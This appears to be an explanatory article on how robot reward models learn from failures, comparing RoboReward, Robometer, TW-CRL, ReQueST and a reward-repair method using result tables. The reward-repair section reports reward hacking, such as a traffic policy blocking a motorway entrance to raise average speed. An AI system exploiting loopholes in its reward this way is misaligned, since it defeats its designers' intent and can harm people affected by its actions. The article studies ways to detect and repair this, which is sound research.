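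### How RoboReward learned from artificial failures

Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 successful episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. They added RoboArena's rollouts, which include real failures with human scores. After relabelling and cutting, they had 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, with different task descriptions in each group. People checked every test example. The researchers then fine-tuned vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the score.

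On the test set, the larger model's predictions were off by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. The same model before fine-tuning was off by 0.892, and GPT-5 mini by 0.691. To measure what the artificial failures contributed, the researchers retrained the smaller model without them:

| Training data | Error on all tests | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
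| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures are needed for a reward model that works across many robots. The overall error supports this, but most groups of test examples come from the same relabelling and cutting process as the training data, so the model may have partly learned how that process makes failures. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, artificial ones made almost no difference. But the model had already trained on real failures from that type of robot, so the experiment doesn't show how much artificial failures would help on a robot for which there are no real ones to train on.

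The researchers also trained policies on a real robot arm and tested each in 20 trials per task. When a person judged every training episode, success rose from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. With RoboReward-8B as the judge, success reached 50% and 80%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model with a benchmark error of 0.906, it reached 10% and 45%. RoboReward was clearly useful, but so few trials can't show precisely how far it falls short of a human judge.

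In simulation, too, reward models with lower error tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But an average error, like the AUROC, can hide a rare class of failures. RoboReward-8B is also the model that made robots open the wrong drawer more often.

### Comparing whole attempts

Artificial failures are easy to label because someone constructed them from a known success. Real failures are harder to label frame by frame. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, for example, it is unclear how much progress it has made at each moment.

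*Robometer* compares videos, so it can learn from failed attempts that have no progress scores. The training process can label a successful attempt as better than a failed one. The training set includes these failures and has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. The model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters.

The comparisons come from three sources. Some pair a success with a recorded failure, or a better attempt with a worse one. Some pair videos of two different tasks but give the instruction for only one, and the mismatched video gets a progress target of zero. The rest pair a video with a rewound version of itself. Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

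The researchers tested each part of this training on 976 trajectories from scenes outside the training set. In the table, the time correlation measures how steadily the scores rise during successful videos, and the ranking score, introduced earlier, measures how well a model orders attempts by quality. Both run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Time correlation | Ranking score | Success score minus failure score |
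|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubles but the time correlation barely changes, so a test that uses only expert videos would show almost none of the improvement. Artificial comparisons account for most of the gain, and recorded failures add to it.

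In a smaller experiment on simulated tasks, adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92. The failures also doubled the amount of data, which may explain part of the increase. On two new simulated tasks, policies learned faster with the model trained with recorded failures than with the models trained without them.

### Failures that no success contains

Rewinding, relabelling and cutting all reuse frames from successful videos. They can change the order of the frames, the instruction or the end point, but they can't show a physical situation that never occurs in a success. For example, they can't produce a video of a knocked-over bowl if no expert knocks one over.

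A rewound video may also show the wrong physics. When a robot really drops a cup, the cup may tip over, break or roll off the table, whereas in a rewound video it returns to where it stood. Rewinding imitates spilling even less well, because a pouring video played backwards shows the nuts flying back into the cup. Tian and colleagues add that altered successes don't faithfully represent failures in which a policy reacts to the results of its own actions, such as when a robot nudges the cup, misjudges its new position and then pushes it further away.

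For relabelling to work, the new instruction must be close enough to the old one. If the wrong instruction is "fold the towel", a model can reject a video of a cup without using the cup's colour. Robometer's mismatched pairs come from a very wide range of tasks, so few of them will differ only in which drawer the robot opens. This could help explain why its scores separated drawers from cups much better than they separated one drawer from another.

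Artificial failures have an advantage over adversarial imitation because they don't turn the robot's own correct rim grips into negative examples. But they don't add any rim grips labelled as successes either, so that grip's score still depends on how the model generalises.

### Learning where failed attempts end

*TW-CRL* uses the agent's failures during learning. It looks for *trap states*, from which the agent can't reach the goal whatever it does. A robot that has pushed an object off the table is in a trap state if it can't pick the object up again.

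The environment doesn't mark these states, so TW-CRL infers them from when they occur. States near the end of a failed attempt are likely to be traps, just as states near the end of a success are likely to be close to the goal. For step t of an episode with T steps, the weight is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (eᵅᵗ − 1)/(eᵅᵀ − 1))ᵗ

With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and 0.97 at step 8. Each state gets the label +w(t) if its attempt succeeded and −w(t) if it failed. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and its output is the reward. After each round of practice, the new attempts are added to the training data.

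Early states get labels near zero, so the reward doesn't penalise a route just because the expert didn't take it. In a maze with traps, the agent found a shortcut that was in none of the 35 demonstrations. In a harder maze, TW-CRL's average return was 201, compared with 114 for GAIL and 64 for SASR, another method that learns from failures. TW-CRL did much better at pushing an object with a robot arm, but only tied with the best alternative at reaching for a target. When the researchers used only successes or only failures in the mazes, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a somewhat lower return.

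For the cup robot, this method could correct both errors. A rim grip that ends with the red cup on the shelf would get positive labels, and a rollout that ends with the wrong cup would get negative ones. But the method requires each rollout to be marked as a success or failure. A simulator can do this automatically, while in a kitchen a person may have to judge every attempt. The labels can also be misleading, because a robot that runs out of time with the cup just above the shelf gets its strongest penalty for that position.

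The agent must also fail before it can learn from a failure, which is acceptable in a maze but not where it could fall down a staircase.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have a person judge imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. An agent acts at random, and a model learns from this experience what situations look like and how actions change them.
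2. The method uses this model to generate new trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. The user labels each move in them as good, neutral or unsafe, and several reward networks train on the answers. This step and the previous one repeat until the user is satisfied.
4. An agent plans its actions with the learned reward.

The reward is the average of the three labels' fixed values, weighted by each label's predicted probability. In the navigation experiment, the values are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the networks predict a 60% chance that a move is good and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, its reward is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so a small risk outweighs a likely benefit.

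To choose a question, ReQueST searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is according to the model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism matters. J measures how useful a label would be, and the method alternates between four versions of it:

| Behaviour shown to the user | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The reward networks disagree about it most | Settle what the networks are unsure of |
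| It has the highest predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward wrongly favours |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of danger |
| It differs most from earlier questions | Cover behaviour that nobody has labelled |

In the navigation experiment, an agent moves across a square towards a goal near the lower left corner and must avoid a trap near the upper right. It starts at the lower left during training, so it rarely comes near the trap, but it starts at the upper right in the test. The demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the first reward networks wrongly predicted that continuing in that direction past the goal would earn even more reward. The feeding robot that moved its spoon past the mouth had learned a similar error. ReQueST's high-reward questions showed positions beyond the goal, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the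 error disappeared.

The final reward model detected all unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. For comparison, Reddy and colleagues also trained reward models with labels only on behaviour that agents had produced in the training environment. Those models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

The researchers designed this task so that ordinary experience would miss the trap. It therefore shows what the method can do, but not how often it is needed. When the agent started in the same place during training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. But it outperformed them in a car-racing game where the starting conditions also stayed the same, partly because its low-reward questions supplied examples of driving off the road.

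In the navigation task, ReQueST's questions had to be generated without regard to realism to cover positions the agent couldn't easily reach. In the racing game, however, unrealistic images were hard to interpret, and questions that followed the predicted dynamics worked best. All the users were simulated and labelled even strange situations correctly, which real people might not do.

ReQueST also doesn't make the whole process safe. The random behaviour in the first step may be dangerous, though engineers can reuse the resulting model for many tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest learning from safe demonstrations instead, but a model trained only on safe data may predict accidents badly. Tian and colleagues propose a similar method for robots, which uses video models to generate many failures from a few real ones.

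### Repairing a reward after the policy exploits it

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* suits an engineer whose hand-written reward is already mostly right:

repaired reward = original reward + g

The network g starts at zero. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and its rollouts will show any loophole it has found. A person compares these rollouts with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. The network then learns from all the comparisons so far.

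The training objective adds two penalties to the usual comparison loss. When the original reward ranks two rollouts correctly, the method keeps g small on both. When it ranks them wrongly, the method keeps g small only on the preferred rollout, so training tends to fix the ranking by lowering the rejected rollout's score. Both penalties fade over time, in case the original reward needs other changes.

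Suppose the cup robot's original reward is 1 for any cup on the shelf and 0 otherwise, so a rollout with the red cup scores the same as one with the wrong cup. A person prefers the rollout with the red cup. Raising the red cup's score to 4 or lowering the wrong cup's score to −2 would make the difference 3, which predicts this preference with 95% probability. But if the red cup is out of reach, the robot still gets a reward of 1 for shelving the wrong cup after the first change, while after the second it does better by doing nothing.

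The researchers tested the method on four tasks with known loopholes. In the traffic task, for example, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy learned to block a motorway entrance so that no slow cars could join. After two rounds of repair, the method did better than every alternative in three tasks, and in the traffic task it matched a method that learned its whole reward from comparisons. It also did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was random, so the reference doesn't have to be good.

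Both parts of the method helped. Performance was lower and less stable in every task with the ordinary comparison loss. Learning with the new loss was slower in all but the traffic task when the comparisons didn't use the reference policy in the way the method prescribes.

The comparisons were simulated from the true reward. They covered whole trajectories, which a person could find hard to judge. In the task of managing blood glucose, a trajectory has 5,760 steps.

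### The price of a label and the reach of a method

The methods require different kinds of human work, and most of the papers measure it differently, so the table compares what a person has to do for each one.

| Method | Human work | Can it reach a failure nobody has imagined? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding and cutting | None beyond the demonstrations | No, it only rearranges successes |
| Relabelling in RoboReward | None for each new example, though people checked the test set | Only if the language model proposes an instruction that describes it |
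| Comparisons in Robometer | Knowing which recorded attempts were better | Only if some robot has already made it |
| TW-CRL | Judging whether each rollout succeeded, unless the environment does | Yes, after the agent has failed that way |
| ReQueST | Labelling each move in an imagined trajectory | Yes, if the model of the environment can generate it |
| Reward repair | Writing a first reward and comparing pairs of rollouts | Yes, after a policy has produced it |

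The number of labels needed to find a failure depends on which behaviour the person sees. With the learned rewards from the earlier calculation, the wrong cup appears in 4% of the initial policy's rollouts, so a person who watches ten of them has a 34% chance of seeing it. After training at β = 0.2, it appears in 19% of rollouts, and the chance rises to 88%. This favours reward repair, which is based on the policy's behaviour after optimisation, as long as training happens where a wrong cup does no harm.

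If the person were shown only the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, they would keep seeing correct rollouts while the mistake spread, because rollouts with the wrong cup score below the usual success. ReQueST's other questions might reveal the mistake, especially if the reward networks disagree about it.

The person also has to recognise the failure when they see it. Reddy and colleagues warn that users may be unable to judge behaviour whose effects take a long time to appear, such as running a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest helping users evaluate such behaviour, for example with other AI systems trained for that purpose. The rewards used to train those systems would then have to be reliable too.
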